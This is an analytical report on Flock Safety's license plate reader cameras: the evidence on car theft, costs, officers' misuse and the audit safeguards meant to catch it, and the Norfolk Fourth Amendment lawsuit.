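The two randomised experiments that researchers cite most often are over a decade old, and both tested readers mounted on police cars. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues picked 30 high-crime places and randomly assigned 15 of them to get patrols with plate readers. The places were in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, according to Carr's *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*. The patrols had no detectable effect on crime. CEBCP's *Micro Places*,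 part of a database that grades policing research, rates the experiment "very rigorous". But Lum and colleagues called the intervention "limited", so longer or heavier use might have produced a different result.

The Arizona experiment better isolates what plate readers add to ordinary police work. In Mesa, a squad of four officers made short daily visits to randomly chosen stretches of road over 15 two-week periods. The squad used readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others, so the experiment could compare patrols with and without readers. Christopher Koper, Bruce Taylor and Daniel Woods describe the design in *A randomized test of initial and residual deterrence from directed patrols*.

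With readers, the auto theft unit checked eight to ten times as many plates, got nearly three times as many hits for stolen vehicles and recovered twice as many vehicles, according to a summary by Criminal Justice Online (2015). Each plate checked was therefore about a third as likely to produce a hit, probably because officers checking by hand pick cars that look suspicious.

But car theft didn't fall in the Arizona trial, according to Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers who reviewed the research in City Journal. The trial is good evidence that license plate readers help police catch car thieves, but it is also a reason not to assume that the readers will reduce theft.

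### Fixed cameras

Neither trial provides much evidence about Flock's network. An officer in a patrol car with a plate reader can stop a thief at once, while a fixed camera runs all day in one place and builds up a history for detectives to search.

At least two evaluations of fixed networks predate the 2026 study that Mourtgos and Adams call the first. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) followed car theft, vehicle parts and robbery cases in a city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. They looked at how many cases police closed and how quickly, which is the kind of evidence Lexington lacks.

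In another city, police put fixed readers at every entrance and exit. *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate* readers compared crime trends before and after the expansion and linked it to fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes, but not to less violent crime overall. Because the study covered only one city, it's difficult to rule out that something else changed at about the same time and caused the drop.

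In a much larger 2026 study, Mourtgos and Adams combined monthly FBI crime data with Flock's records of when 216 police agencies switched on their first cameras between 2017 and 2023. They compared the change in those agencies' figures with the change elsewhere over the same months. If car theft fell by 15% in towns with new cameras and by 5% in the others, they would attribute the difference to the cameras. That is correct only if car theft would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the new cameras.

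They estimated that in the first year:

- car theft fell by 11%
- car theft fell by 5.2% relative to other property crime
- the share of car thefts that led to an arrest rose by 15.9%
- police recovered cars about six hours sooner, counting only the cars they recovered

Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says the company supplied the installation data but didn't fund the research or influence its design or results.

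The rise in arrests sounds larger than it is. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of car thefts by arrest in 2023. At that rate, police in a town with 1,000 car thefts a year would clear 82. If thefts fell by 11% and the arrest rate rose by 15.9%, they would clear about 85 out of 890. Over three-quarters of the improvement in the rate would come from the drop in thefts, and more than 90% of thefts would still end without an arrest.

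The cameras also did not detectably speed up the return of stolen cars overall. Mourtgos and Adams explain that most recovered cars are found by their owners or turn up abandoned or crashed. That is hard to reconcile with Flock's survey, in which 42% of customers said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen cars in their area. Perhaps "involved" includes cases where a camera had merely recorded the car at some point.

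### Why the 11% may be too high

In *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026), Matthew West, a researcher at the Institute for Justice, examined the working paper. The institute represents drivers who are suing over Flock's cameras, but most of West's criticisms are based on the working paper's own tables.

West's main objection is that the improvements began before the cameras were running. In the agencies that bought cameras, car theft was falling relative to the other agencies in the four months before the first camera went live, and the arrest rate was rising in the last three of those months. A police department with a car theft problem might have put more officers on it and ordered cameras as part of the same effort. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this possibility for arrests. Flock's summary mentions the early rise in arrests but not the early fall in thefts.

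Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) quotes West's point that the 11% appears only when agencies with more theft get more weight. When agencies are weighted equally or by population, the change in thefts isn't statistically significant. Giving high-theft cities more weight is defensible because most car thefts happen there, but those cities are also the most likely to have been taking other steps against theft.

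Car theft relative to other property crime is a better measure, because it had been moving similarly in both groups before the cameras arrived. It shows a smaller drop of 5.2%. If car theft fell by 11% but only by 5.2% relative to other property crime, the other crimes must have fallen by about 6%. So more than half of the 11% could reflect a general decline, unless the cameras also prevented some of those other crimes.

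Even 5.2% could be too high. During the study period, videos on social media set off a wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts. A city that bought cameras at the peak would have seen car theft fall as the wave passed, while other property crime stayed the same. The study is the best evidence so far that fixed cameras reduce car theft, but the effect is probably well below the advertised 11%, and it could be zero. The study doesn't test whether the cameras help solve murders or prevent violence.

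### San Francisco and Atlanta

In two large cities, the same kind of evidence can easily support either side. Rosalsky (2026) examined one of Flock's most impressive examples for NPR in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* According to excerpts on Slashdot, car thefts in San Francisco were almost 59% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2022, and break-ins were down more than 82%. The city's police called plate readers "instrumental".

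San Francisco began installing Flock's cameras only in March 2024. By then a new district attorney had taken a tougher line on prosecution, and police had added patrols and "bait cars" to catch organised thieves. GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), from a local advocacy group, dates the sharp drop in break-ins to September 2023, six months before the first camera. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco's new public safety camera technology delivering early results* reports that property crime was already down 33% on the previous year when the city had installed 100 of its planned 400 cameras. The cameras can't have started the fall in crime, though they may have helped to continue it.

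Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) reports that clearance rates in Atlanta, Flock's home city, haven't improved as the city's camera network has grown. Yet Langley wrote in February 2026 that a detective there had solved 35 homicides the previous year using Flock. Both could be true if detectives used Flock in cases they would have solved anyway, or if something else, such as a shortage of detectives, was pushing the rates down. Atlanta's record is a good reason to doubt that more cameras automatically mean more solved crimes, but without a comparison city it can't show that the cameras failed.

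### The ACLU's 1% figure

The ACLU points out that under 1% of the cars plate readers scan are tied to any wrongdoing, which supports its complaint about mass collection. If the same share applied to Flock's 20 billion scans a month, more than 19.8 billion would be of cars with no tie to wrongdoing.

But the figure is a poor measure of how useful the cameras are to detectives, who may need only one scan out of millions. In Providence, police got the plate number of the Brown University gunman's car from just 14 scans of it. If the city's cameras were as busy as Oakland's, they made about six million scans in the first half of that month, so roughly two in a million showed his car.

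A higher percentage wouldn't necessarily mean better policing either, because a department could raise it by adding every car with an overdue inspection to its hot list.

### What the cameras cost

The Washington Post's price of about $3,000 per camera a year is close to what several cities told Forbes or approved in their budgets:

| City | Cameras | Cost | Cost per camera per year |
|---|---|---|---|
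| Lexington, Kentucky | 100 | $236,000 a year | $2,360 |
| Fort Worth, Texas | 170 | Over $500,000 a year | Over $2,900 |
| Berkeley, California | 52 | $425,000 over two years | About $4,090 |

San Francisco said a $17.3 million state grant was funding its 400 cameras. That would be over $43,000 per camera, far more than elsewhere, so the grant presumably pays for other things too.

The cameras' value for money depends heavily on how much crime a town has. The typical agency in the 2026 study had 23 cameras after a year, which would cost about $69,000 annually at the Post's price. In a town with 500 car thefts a year, an 11% reduction would prevent 55 thefts, at about $1,250 each. If the true reduction is 5.2%, each prevented theft costs about $2,650. In a town with only 50 thefts a year, the cost per prevented theft rises to between $12,500 and $26,500. These figures exclude officers' time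 and the loss of privacy, as well as any benefit from solving other crimes.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025) reviewed many tests of license plate readers in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*. They concluded that isolated results can't establish whether the technology is cost-effective, and found that its effect depends heavily on how each police department uses it. For example, an alert about a stolen car is little use if no officer is free to respond.

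### A study that would settle it

West thinks it's unrealistic to decide at random which police agencies get cameras. It would be easier to randomise *when* they get them, using cities that have already decided to buy:

1. Researchers pair cities of similar size with similar recent trends in car theft.
2. A coin toss decides which city in each pair gets its cameras now and which waits a year.
3. Before the first camera goes up, the researchers publish what they will measure and how they will weight the cities.
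4. They compare thefts, arrests, clearances and convictions in each pair, and check whether crime has moved to neighbouring towns.

The coin toss would deal with West's main objection. A city that is already cracking down on theft would be as likely to wait as to go first, so crackdowns wouldn't consistently make the cameras look better. Publishing the plan would stop anyone from choosing the most favourable average afterwards.

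The study would need many cities, because a 5% effect is easy to miss. In a town with about 100 car thefts a year, the number can easily vary by ten from one year to the next by chance. Murders are rarer, so researchers would probably have to combine data from all the cities to measure how often and how quickly police solve them.

In *Do license plate readers enhance initial and residual deterrent effects of patrols*, Koper and colleagues randomly assigned 33 hot spots in a large suburban area to patrols with or without plate readers for four and a half months. A single city could run a similar trial with fixed cameras by listing more suitable junctions than it can afford to cover and choosing at random which ones get cameras.

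Flock's new seven-day recommendation also makes it possible to test how long police need to keep scans, because some cities will switch from 30 days while others will switch later or not at all. If clearance rates don't fall in the cities that switch, it will be hard to justify keeping everyone's scans for the other 23 days.

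## Misuse by officers, and whether audits can catch it

Some officers search Flock for personal reasons. In 2024 the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, kept texting his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, about where she had been, sometimes within minutes. Bakely, who lives about 15 miles away in Jefferson, put up cameras at home, bought a device for finding hidden ones and asked mechanics to check her car for trackers before he told her he had used Flock. The Washington Post reports that he searched for her license plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. State investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

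### The known cases

By August 2026 the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of making unauthorised plate reader searches. Forty-six had used Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In the rest, the authorities hadn't said who the targets were.

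The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) covers only officers who tracked romantic interests, but it includes every brand of plate reader. It draws on press reports and public records, and most of its cases date from 2024 or later. The Institute for Justice had counted 28 cases by 30 July and about 90 by November.

Misuse probably didn't triple in under four months. More people were checking the logs after the Post's story, and many of the newly listed officers had been running searches for a year or more. One of them, in Haines City, Florida, allegedly looked for his estranged wife's car over 700 times starting in September 2024.

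Three of the cases give an idea of the scale:

- In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief searched for his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in a little over four months, and followed them in his police vehicle. He resigned.
- In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer with searching for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, over about two months. Hawley writes that the officer gave the reason "investigation" for all 179 searches.
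- In Albany County, New York, an investigator at the sheriff's office faces charges over more than 4,000 searches, almost 3,000 of them for her ex-girlfriend's plate.

Some of the other allegations involve even more searches. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, is accused of running over 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, and a deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, is accused of running more than 6,000. It doesn't take sophisticated software to notice a plate that appears in a log thousands of times. The alleged searches went on for so long because nobody checked the logs, or because those who did took no action.

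An officer can also search on someone else's behalf. In September 2026 San Jose police said an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that the department fired the officer but that he wasn't charged, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate reader data. In Charlotte, North Carolina, an officer used Flock to learn from a licence plate that a drug dealer's customer was an undercover officer, then warned the dealer.

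### Why nobody knows the true rate

Flock told the Post that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Forty-six out of 140,000 is about one in 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases "truly a nonissue" and credited Flock with exposing officers who would otherwise have escaped punishment.

But those 46 are only the officers who got caught. In its August reply to Flock, the ACLU pointed out that nobody knows whether the company's auditing tools catch 95% of violators or 5%. The 46 known cases would imply about 48 offenders if all methods of detection together had caught 95% of them, and about 920, or one in 150 users, if they had caught 5%.

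How cases came to light suggests that police departments miss a lot of misuse. According to the Institute for Justice, only a few of the dozens of cases it had analysed by early September began with an internal investigation, and most surfaced after a victim complained. Its list doesn't always include how a case began, but six are listed as found through an audit and five through reporters. For example, a Post reporter's questions about odd search patterns led to an investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana.

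Where the cases happened also suggests that detection is uneven. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents in a wider Institute for Justice database, which includes wrongful stops, happened in Georgia. That is a third of the incidents, and Georgia has about 3% of the US population. Georgia is Flock's home state and may have more cameras than most states, but it also has a law that specifically makes plate reader misuse a crime and a state bureau that investigates it. Officers elsewhere may be no more honest but less likely to be investigated.

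An officer fired in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly. He had an obvious motive to say so, and his former chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. An outside reviewer could test such claims fairly by drawing 1,000 searches at random from a department's log and asking for the case file behind each. Some legitimate searches would have no file, so the share without one would overstate the rate of improper searches with no case behind them, but it would be far more informative than counting arrests of officers.

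Misuse of police databases is an old problem. Ian Adams, one of the criminologists behind the 2026 study of car theft, said in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) that anybody with policing experience could have foreseen officers' "curiosity searches", which have also been a problem with FBI databases. Langley has also said that Flock knew of the risk nine years ago. An ordinary registration check gives an officer an address, while a plate reader search can also show where the driver was that morning.

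### Searches connected with protest and speech

An officer who stalks an ex breaks every department's rules. Political surveillance is harder to define and detect, because the officer may be doing what the department wants.

EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) analysed ten months of nationwide searches and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Some of these may have been proper. A detective investigating an assault or a broken window at a protest might well type "protest" as the reason, but so could an officer listing everyone who attended. To tell these searches apart, a reviewer would need to know whether a particular crime had happened and why police connected that car with it.

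EFF's count also depends on officers being honest. An officer who wanted to hide political surveillance would leave out the word "protest", so the true number is probably higher.

According to the ACLU, police in Kansas used the cameras to pursue a man who had written an op-ed criticizing their department. If they had no other reason to look for him, they were punishing him for his opinion, and people who heard about it would have good reason to keep quiet. One such search, once known, can harm public debate more than hundreds that stay secret, though the secret ones are just as wrong.

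Auditing software is unlikely to help much when a police chief has approved the misuse, such as a search for a critic's car, because it sends its warnings to the chief's own department.

### What an audit log can prove

Once someone suspects an officer, the audit log is excellent evidence because it records who searched for which plate and when. Investigators can compare the searches with the officer's shifts, text messages and relationships, as they did in many of the known cases.

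The stated reason is much weaker evidence, because the officer supplies it and the software can't tell whether it's true. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, and a criminal complaint says he labelled his searches as "welfare" checks. Officers elsewhere entered "hehehe" and "LMAO" as reasons, and their searches still ran. Anyone who reads the log can spot entries like those, but "investigation" would not stand out even if it were false.

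Vague reasons are also too common to help a supervisor identify suspicious searches. The campaign group DeFlock Joplin obtained logs from police in Joplin, Missouri, and said that 85% of the searches had a one-word reason and under 3% were linked to a criminal case.

Even the user's name in an audit log can be wrong. An Indianapolis officer is accused of using a colleague's log-in to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so anyone checking the log would have started with the colleague.

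Audits also depend on who does the checking. At least five people on the Institute for Justice's list were police chiefs or sheriffs. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges after allegedly misusing it himself. Bakely didn't feel safe asking her ex-boyfriend's department for help. In August 2025, a judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the stalking was still going on, although the proof was in her ex-boyfriend's search log.

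She eventually found it on Have I Been Flocked?, a site built from logs that police have released under public records laws. Drivers can check there whether a plate is among 4.7 million that police have searched for. The site also exposed the Milwaukee officer, whose alleged victims looked themselves up. A public log is risky because a suspect can check whether police are interested in his car. But it also lets the car's owner see a bad search, and she has the best reason to recognise it. A supervisor might see nothing strange in "investigation" next to an unfamiliar plate, while the owner would know if her ex was an officer.

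### Audit Assistance

Flock's main answer to unread logs is Audit Assistance, which it launched in April 2026 as part of what Police Magazine (2026) calls a suite of compliance products. The software scans officers' searches for unusual activity, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers, and notifies a supervisor. According to Techlicious, searches for the same plate under several different case numbers are another useful sign of misuse.

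Police departments didn't have to turn it on. A Flock spokesman told the Post that roughly one in four agencies had done so, and on 13 August the company put the figure at more than a third of its customers. Some may have signed up after the Post's story appeared on 2 August.

Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after Audit Assistance flagged signs of misconduct. Savannah's department fired six employees, four of them officers, and said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function. In Albany, New York, an outside tip started the investigation, and Audit Assistance played no part in it.

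Flock reports that departments identified more misuse after it launched the tool. That is encouraging, but departments would also find more misuse if the tool caught only the most careless offenders. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to test it. The evaluator could plant fake stalking patterns among real searches and count how many the tool flags. Some of these could imitate an officer who searches only twice a week and varies the stated reason. The evaluator should also count false alarms, because supervisors who get dozens a week will stop reading the alerts.

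Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice said the Norfolk lawsuit had shown that review can't be effective when the people doing the audits are understaffed. Audits required by law, or monthly by Missouri's new executive order, have the same problem if departments don't give anyone time to do them.

### The August safeguards

Flock announced its largest set of changes on 13 August, eleven days after the Post's story. According to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), the company will make Audit Assistance and case numbers compulsory for every police customer by the end of 2026, but the new retention period will be optional.

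EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) still calls the seven-day retention default the most consequential change, partly because Flock has sometimes charged for longer retention and some towns may not want to pay. The ACLU thinks the new default may be a step in the right direction but would prefer 48 hours.

Shorter retention would have done little to protect Bakely. Her ex-boyfriend wanted to know where she was that day, and a scan from that morning would still be available under a seven-day or 48-hour limit. Shorter retention would help more against a jealous officer who wants to know where someone was over the previous month.

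The new case-number rule adds to the ACLU's worry that Evidence Mode will weaken the seven-day limit. In a statement that the ACLU quotes, Flock said the mode preserves data "when a search is tied to a case number", and nearly every search will soon need one. If the software applied that wording literally, almost every search would preserve data, including a stalker's. Langley describes the mode more narrowly, writing that detectives can choose to preserve specific data for an active investigation. A council should find out which description matches the software before it relies on the limit.

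The required case number is a bigger obstacle to stalkers. Officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that links the search to a case. They can skip it in an emergency, but Flock will flag the search for review. According to EFF, Langley told the BBC that groups such as the ACLU and EFF had been right about this and that case numbers should be compulsory.

The ACLU's reply dismissed the case number as another version of the typed reason, which officers had easily got around, and asked why making a failed measure compulsory would improve it. Yet Jay Stanley, also of the ACLU, had just told the Post that every search should require a case number because it would "make lying harder and detection easier". Stanley has the better argument, because a supervisor can open case 26-1043 and see whether the plate has any connection with it, but has nothing to check a typed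 reason like "investigation" against.

Under a rule like this, the Milwaukee officer couldn't have used "investigation" 179 times. He would have had to link the plates to a real case, invent one or claim 179 emergencies, and each of these leaves a record. But the rule deters officers only if someone checks those records, or if the software at least rejects case numbers that don't exist. Langley writes that results from agencies already using the codes are "promising", but gives no figures.

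Requiring a case number would be least effective against an officer whose target is part of a real case. In San Jose, the officer's cousin was the suspect in a domestic violence complaint that presumably had a case number. In Goodyear, Arizona, an officer resigned during an investigation, and later reporting found that he had searched 36 times for the license plate of a female crime victim, whose case would also have had a number.

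Compulsory Audit Assistance should catch many of the people who misuse Flock through frequent searches, as long as the person who gets the warning isn't the offender. The Albany County investigator's searches are the kind it's designed to detect. It will probably miss people who need only one search, such as the emergency dispatcher in Mansfield, Ohio, who used Flock to find a woman and ask for her phone number. EFF objects that Flock is offering to fix a problem it created by building a system that tracks everyone.

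Flock will also lock out any user whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour, until an administrator reviews it. This is the only one of the changes that can interrupt a stalker when no supervisor is checking. How well it works depends on the threshold. Suppose the software locked out anyone who searched for one plate ten times in a week. The Milwaukee officer averaged about 14 searches a week for his girlfriend's plate, so at a steady pace he would have lost access in the first week. The Sedgwick chief averaged about 12 searches a week, but if he divided them evenly between two cars, he would never have reached ten for either. A lower threshold would have stopped him, but it would also have locked out detectives who have good reason to check for a fugitive's car every few hours.

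The lockout also may not stop a chief, because in a small department he may be the administrator who decides whether to restore access, or that person's boss. Flock could instead send warnings about senior officers to a city attorney or a state agency. This would also have helped in Braselton and in Creve Coeur, Illinois, where the chief allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife.

Since the start of August, everyone logging in has needed a second form of identification as well as a password. This makes it harder to use a colleague's account without the colleague noticing, but it doesn't help if the colleague is willing. The new offence filter for outside agencies is aimed mainly at immigration searches. A stalker could get past it by giving a false reason, such as "missing person", as the ACLU says officers did with the earlier filter.

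Milwaukee's police removed most officers' access to Flock after their scandal. Officers without an account can't run searches themselves, whether or not anybody audits the log. Patrol officers have to ask a colleague to search for them, which may be slow in an emergency but also means that a second person hears the reason.

None of these measures gives outsiders any control over the searches. EFF and the Institute for Justice want a judge to approve searches of stored scans. EFF also asks what would stop Flock from reversing the changes later, when it is under less pressure.

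Flock announced new anti-abuse technology on 2 December, the same day it cut 28% of its staff (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). The timing is awkward because the company has less than a month to get case numbers and Audit Assistance working for thousands of police departments, which will need help from the remaining staff. The new technology needs the same independent testing as Audit Assistance before anyone treats it as a solution.

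### What police departments publish

Flock also encourages police to publish transparency portals. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of where the cameras are and how agencies report using them, examined 1,517 of these portals in November. Flock says its cameras are in more than 6,000 communities, so if each community had one police agency, only about a quarter of the agencies would have a portal.

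Agencies that publish portals may well be more open than the rest, so figures from the portals may not represent the whole country. Pew took the camera locations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map that at least doesn't depend on what police choose to disclose.

Departments also decide what to post on their portals. In Connecticut, Inside Investigator's *Silent Watchers* found that many agencies had no portal, and that some portals left out the number of cameras or the agencies with which the department shares data. The ACLU of Rhode Island found only two departments in the state, Foster and Newport, that posted their audit logs.

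The missing logs matter most for catching misuse. A portal might report that officers ran 900 searches last month, but the total would be the same if an officer had used 100 of them to look for his ex-wife. With the log, somebody might notice that one user kept searching for the same plate, even if the department replaced each plate with a code to keep the public from identifying the car. Flock could make a log with coded plates standard on every portal without waiting for a new law.

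### Exposed cameras and sales demonstrations

An audit of police searches doesn't cover people who get into the system without a police account. In 2025, anyone could watch video feeds from at least 60 Condor cameras online, download 30 days of recordings and change the settings. Flock said a misconfiguration had affected a limited number of devices and that it had fixed the problem. In November 2025 a researcher found that some of the company's server logs were also public, and Flock secured them the following month.

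These were video cameras and server records, not the main database of plate scans, so they don't show that strangers could look up a driver's movements across the country. But they are a reason not to rely on the company's security assurances. In August Langley said the security firm Bishop Fox was reviewing Flock's products, promised to publish a summary in September, and set up a programme for researchers to report flaws. An outside review is much more useful than an assurance, especially if the published summary includes the serious flaws as well as the fixes.

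Flock employees have also had access to customers' cameras. In April 2026, 404 Media reported that sales staff had demonstrated the product with video from a Jewish community centre in Dunwoody, Georgia. The feeds included a children's gymnastics room, a playground, a school and a pool. Langley apologised for "poor judgment", while the company said claims of inappropriate conduct by its employees were false.

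Even a parent who suspects the sales staff of nothing sinister could object to Flock using pictures of the children to sell cameras. The centre had cameras to protect children, and the company could have hired actors or filmed its own car park instead.

The compulsory case numbers and audits apply to police customers, so they wouldn't have prevented these demonstrations. They also don't cover private customers, which often have less oversight than police departments, according to *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026). A member of an association's board could use the association's own cameras to find out when a neighbour comes home, without entering a case number.

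## Whether a warrant is required

A Norfolk police officer can look up where a car has been without a warrant, but has to enter a case or call number, an offence and a brief explanation. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search, which means convincing a judge that they have probable cause. Looking up a plate in Flock counts as a search under the amendment only if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

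Both sides in the Norfolk lawsuit accept that police can photograph one plate on one public street without a warrant. They disagree about whether police need one to take millions of photographs and keep them for any authorised officer to search for a car. Norfolk's cameras counted about 41 million passing vehicles in four weeks of spring 2025.

### From one car to a whole city

The argument turns on four earlier cases, three from the Supreme Court and one from the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

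In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, because anyone could have watched him. Judges who side with police on plate readers often start with this ruling. But police had used the beeper to follow one suspect on one trip, and the justices left open how they would rule on "dragnet type law enforcement practices".

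In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device. The Court ruled against them because they had attached the device to the suspect's property, which a camera on a pole doesn't do. In separate opinions, five justices also raised privacy objections to the tracking itself. Four of them reasoned that people had never expected police to record a car's every movement for weeks, since police didn't have the staff for it.

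The Court built on those opinions in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 12,898 location records for a robbery suspect's phone, about 101 a day, without a warrant. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that the records could reveal a person's religious, political and sexual associations, that they cost police very little to get, and that police could use them to trace the past movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time. All of this applies to plate readers to some degree. But the Court also called its decision narrow and said it wasn't questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

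The closest precedent is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 2021. Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day, and police kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, and the planes didn't fly at night or in bad weather. A narrow majority still held that police needed a warrant to look at the images, because officers could identify people from where the dots went.

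### "Not today" in Norfolk

Two drivers sued Norfolk in 2024. Lee Schmidt is a Navy veteran who lives in the city, and Crystal Arrington is a healthcare worker from Portsmouth who often drives clients to appointments there. Early in 2025 Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead, writing that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice. On 27 January 2026, after both sides had produced their evidence, he ruled for the city.

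Davis, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, first ruled that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the collection and storage of the photographs, because the cameras kept recording their cars, but not police look-ups, because no officer had looked up their plates outside the lawsuit. The city argued that this should end the case, since photographs that nobody examines don't reveal anyone's movements. Davis thought the city would win on that basis, but he also considered what police could learn if they examined the photographs.

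The judge concluded that police couldn't learn enough about drivers' movements from Norfolk's Flock cameras to need a warrant. The city has 176 cameras in 75 clusters, spread over 66 square miles and about 1,700 miles of road. In four and a half months, they recorded Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Both cars were among the 5% with the most full plate matches, so most drivers would have fewer records. The phone records in *Carpenter* had 30 to 50 times as many entries a day. A phone also goes indoors with its owner, while a Flock camera records a car only when it is in view.

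Davis compared the system to laying a black sheet with 75 holes over every aerial photograph of Baltimore. He accepted that police might reconstruct one route or link a car to one church, but not that they could reconstruct all of a person's movements. He wrote that surveillance by plate reader could become too intrusive at some point, but that it had not yet done so in Norfolk.

He also said his answer might change if a city had a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next", because a court might then follow the separate opinions in *Jones*. But he refused to rule on that kind of network, which Norfolk didn't have.

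### The appeal

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit in case No. 26-1227. In the Institute for Justice's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026), their lawyers argue that Davis set too high a standard. In the Baltimore case, the same court had distinguished short-term tracking, which police could always do, from prolonged tracking that reveals someone's habits. Baltimore's planes didn't record all of anyone's movements either, since there were gaps at night and in bad weather. The lawyers say those gaps didn't excuse Baltimore's police, so gaps between cameras shouldn't excuse Norfolk's.

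They have a good point about the roads. Davis emphasised how little of the road network the cameras cover, but police put them at busy junctions and on the routes into the city, where drivers are likely to pass. In 2023 the police chief, Mark Talbot, told the council that drivers would struggle to go any real distance "without running into a camera somewhere".

Chad Higdon-Topaz, a mathematician who testified for the plaintiffs, modelled more than 15,000 typical trips in Norfolk. About 79% passed at least one of the city's cameras, and in 55% police could infer part of the route from the first and last sightings. For a driver who regularly makes six different trips, he put the chance that police could reconstruct at least three of them at 78%. That is close to the figure produced by treating the trips as independent, each with a slightly better than even chance of being reconstructed. Real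 drivers vary more, because police might be unable to reconstruct any of the six trips if the driver's whole routine lies in a part of the city with few cameras.

The plaintiffs' other expert, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, used their actual records to infer when and how often Schmidt went to his supermarket. He also inferred when Arrington visited her father, and how long she stayed, on a day when cameras recorded her car 14 times. He admitted these inferences weren't certain, and the city's expert, the labour economist Valentin Estevez, called them speculative.

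Estevez calculated an average of 3.2 sightings a day for Schmidt and 2.1 for Arrington, including days with no sightings. He discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete, although officers can sometimes find those images by searching for the car's description.

The cost of the cameras supports the plaintiffs' comparison with *Carpenter*, because no police department could previously have afforded to watch every driver at so many places day and night. Norfolk pays $2,500 per camera a year, or $440,000 for all 176. Posting one officer at each of the 75 clusters around the clock would take 657,000 hours a year, so the cameras do a similar job for about 67 cents an hour.

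The Institute for Justice also argues from history. It says that a "search" in the eighteenth century was any purposeful investigation, and that the framers of the Fourth Amendment particularly wanted to prevent general warrants, which let officials search people without suspecting them individually. Norfolk's officers made over 230,000 look-ups before anyone in the department read the audit log. One officer repeatedly gave the reason "protestor identification". These facts are good evidence of how much discretion officers had, but Davis held that precedent ruled out the historical test. The Institute for Justice may be making the argument mainly for the Supreme Court.

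### Thirty rulings for Flock

On the day of the Norfolk ruling, Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said in Flock Safety's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026) that more than 30 state and federal courts had found no Fourth Amendment search in the use of fixed plate readers. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* argues that the cameras are a traditional investigative aid and can't follow anyone continuously by themselves. The company wants courts to judge how a system works now, not what it might become. The federal government filed a statement supporting Norfolk in the trial court.

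Some of the 30 rulings involved very little data. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* describes *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 Virginia case in which police found only three photographs of the defendant's car from a 30-day period. Judges also rely on one another's reasoning, so the rulings aren't independent assessments. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge ruled for the police but called the question "close and difficult".

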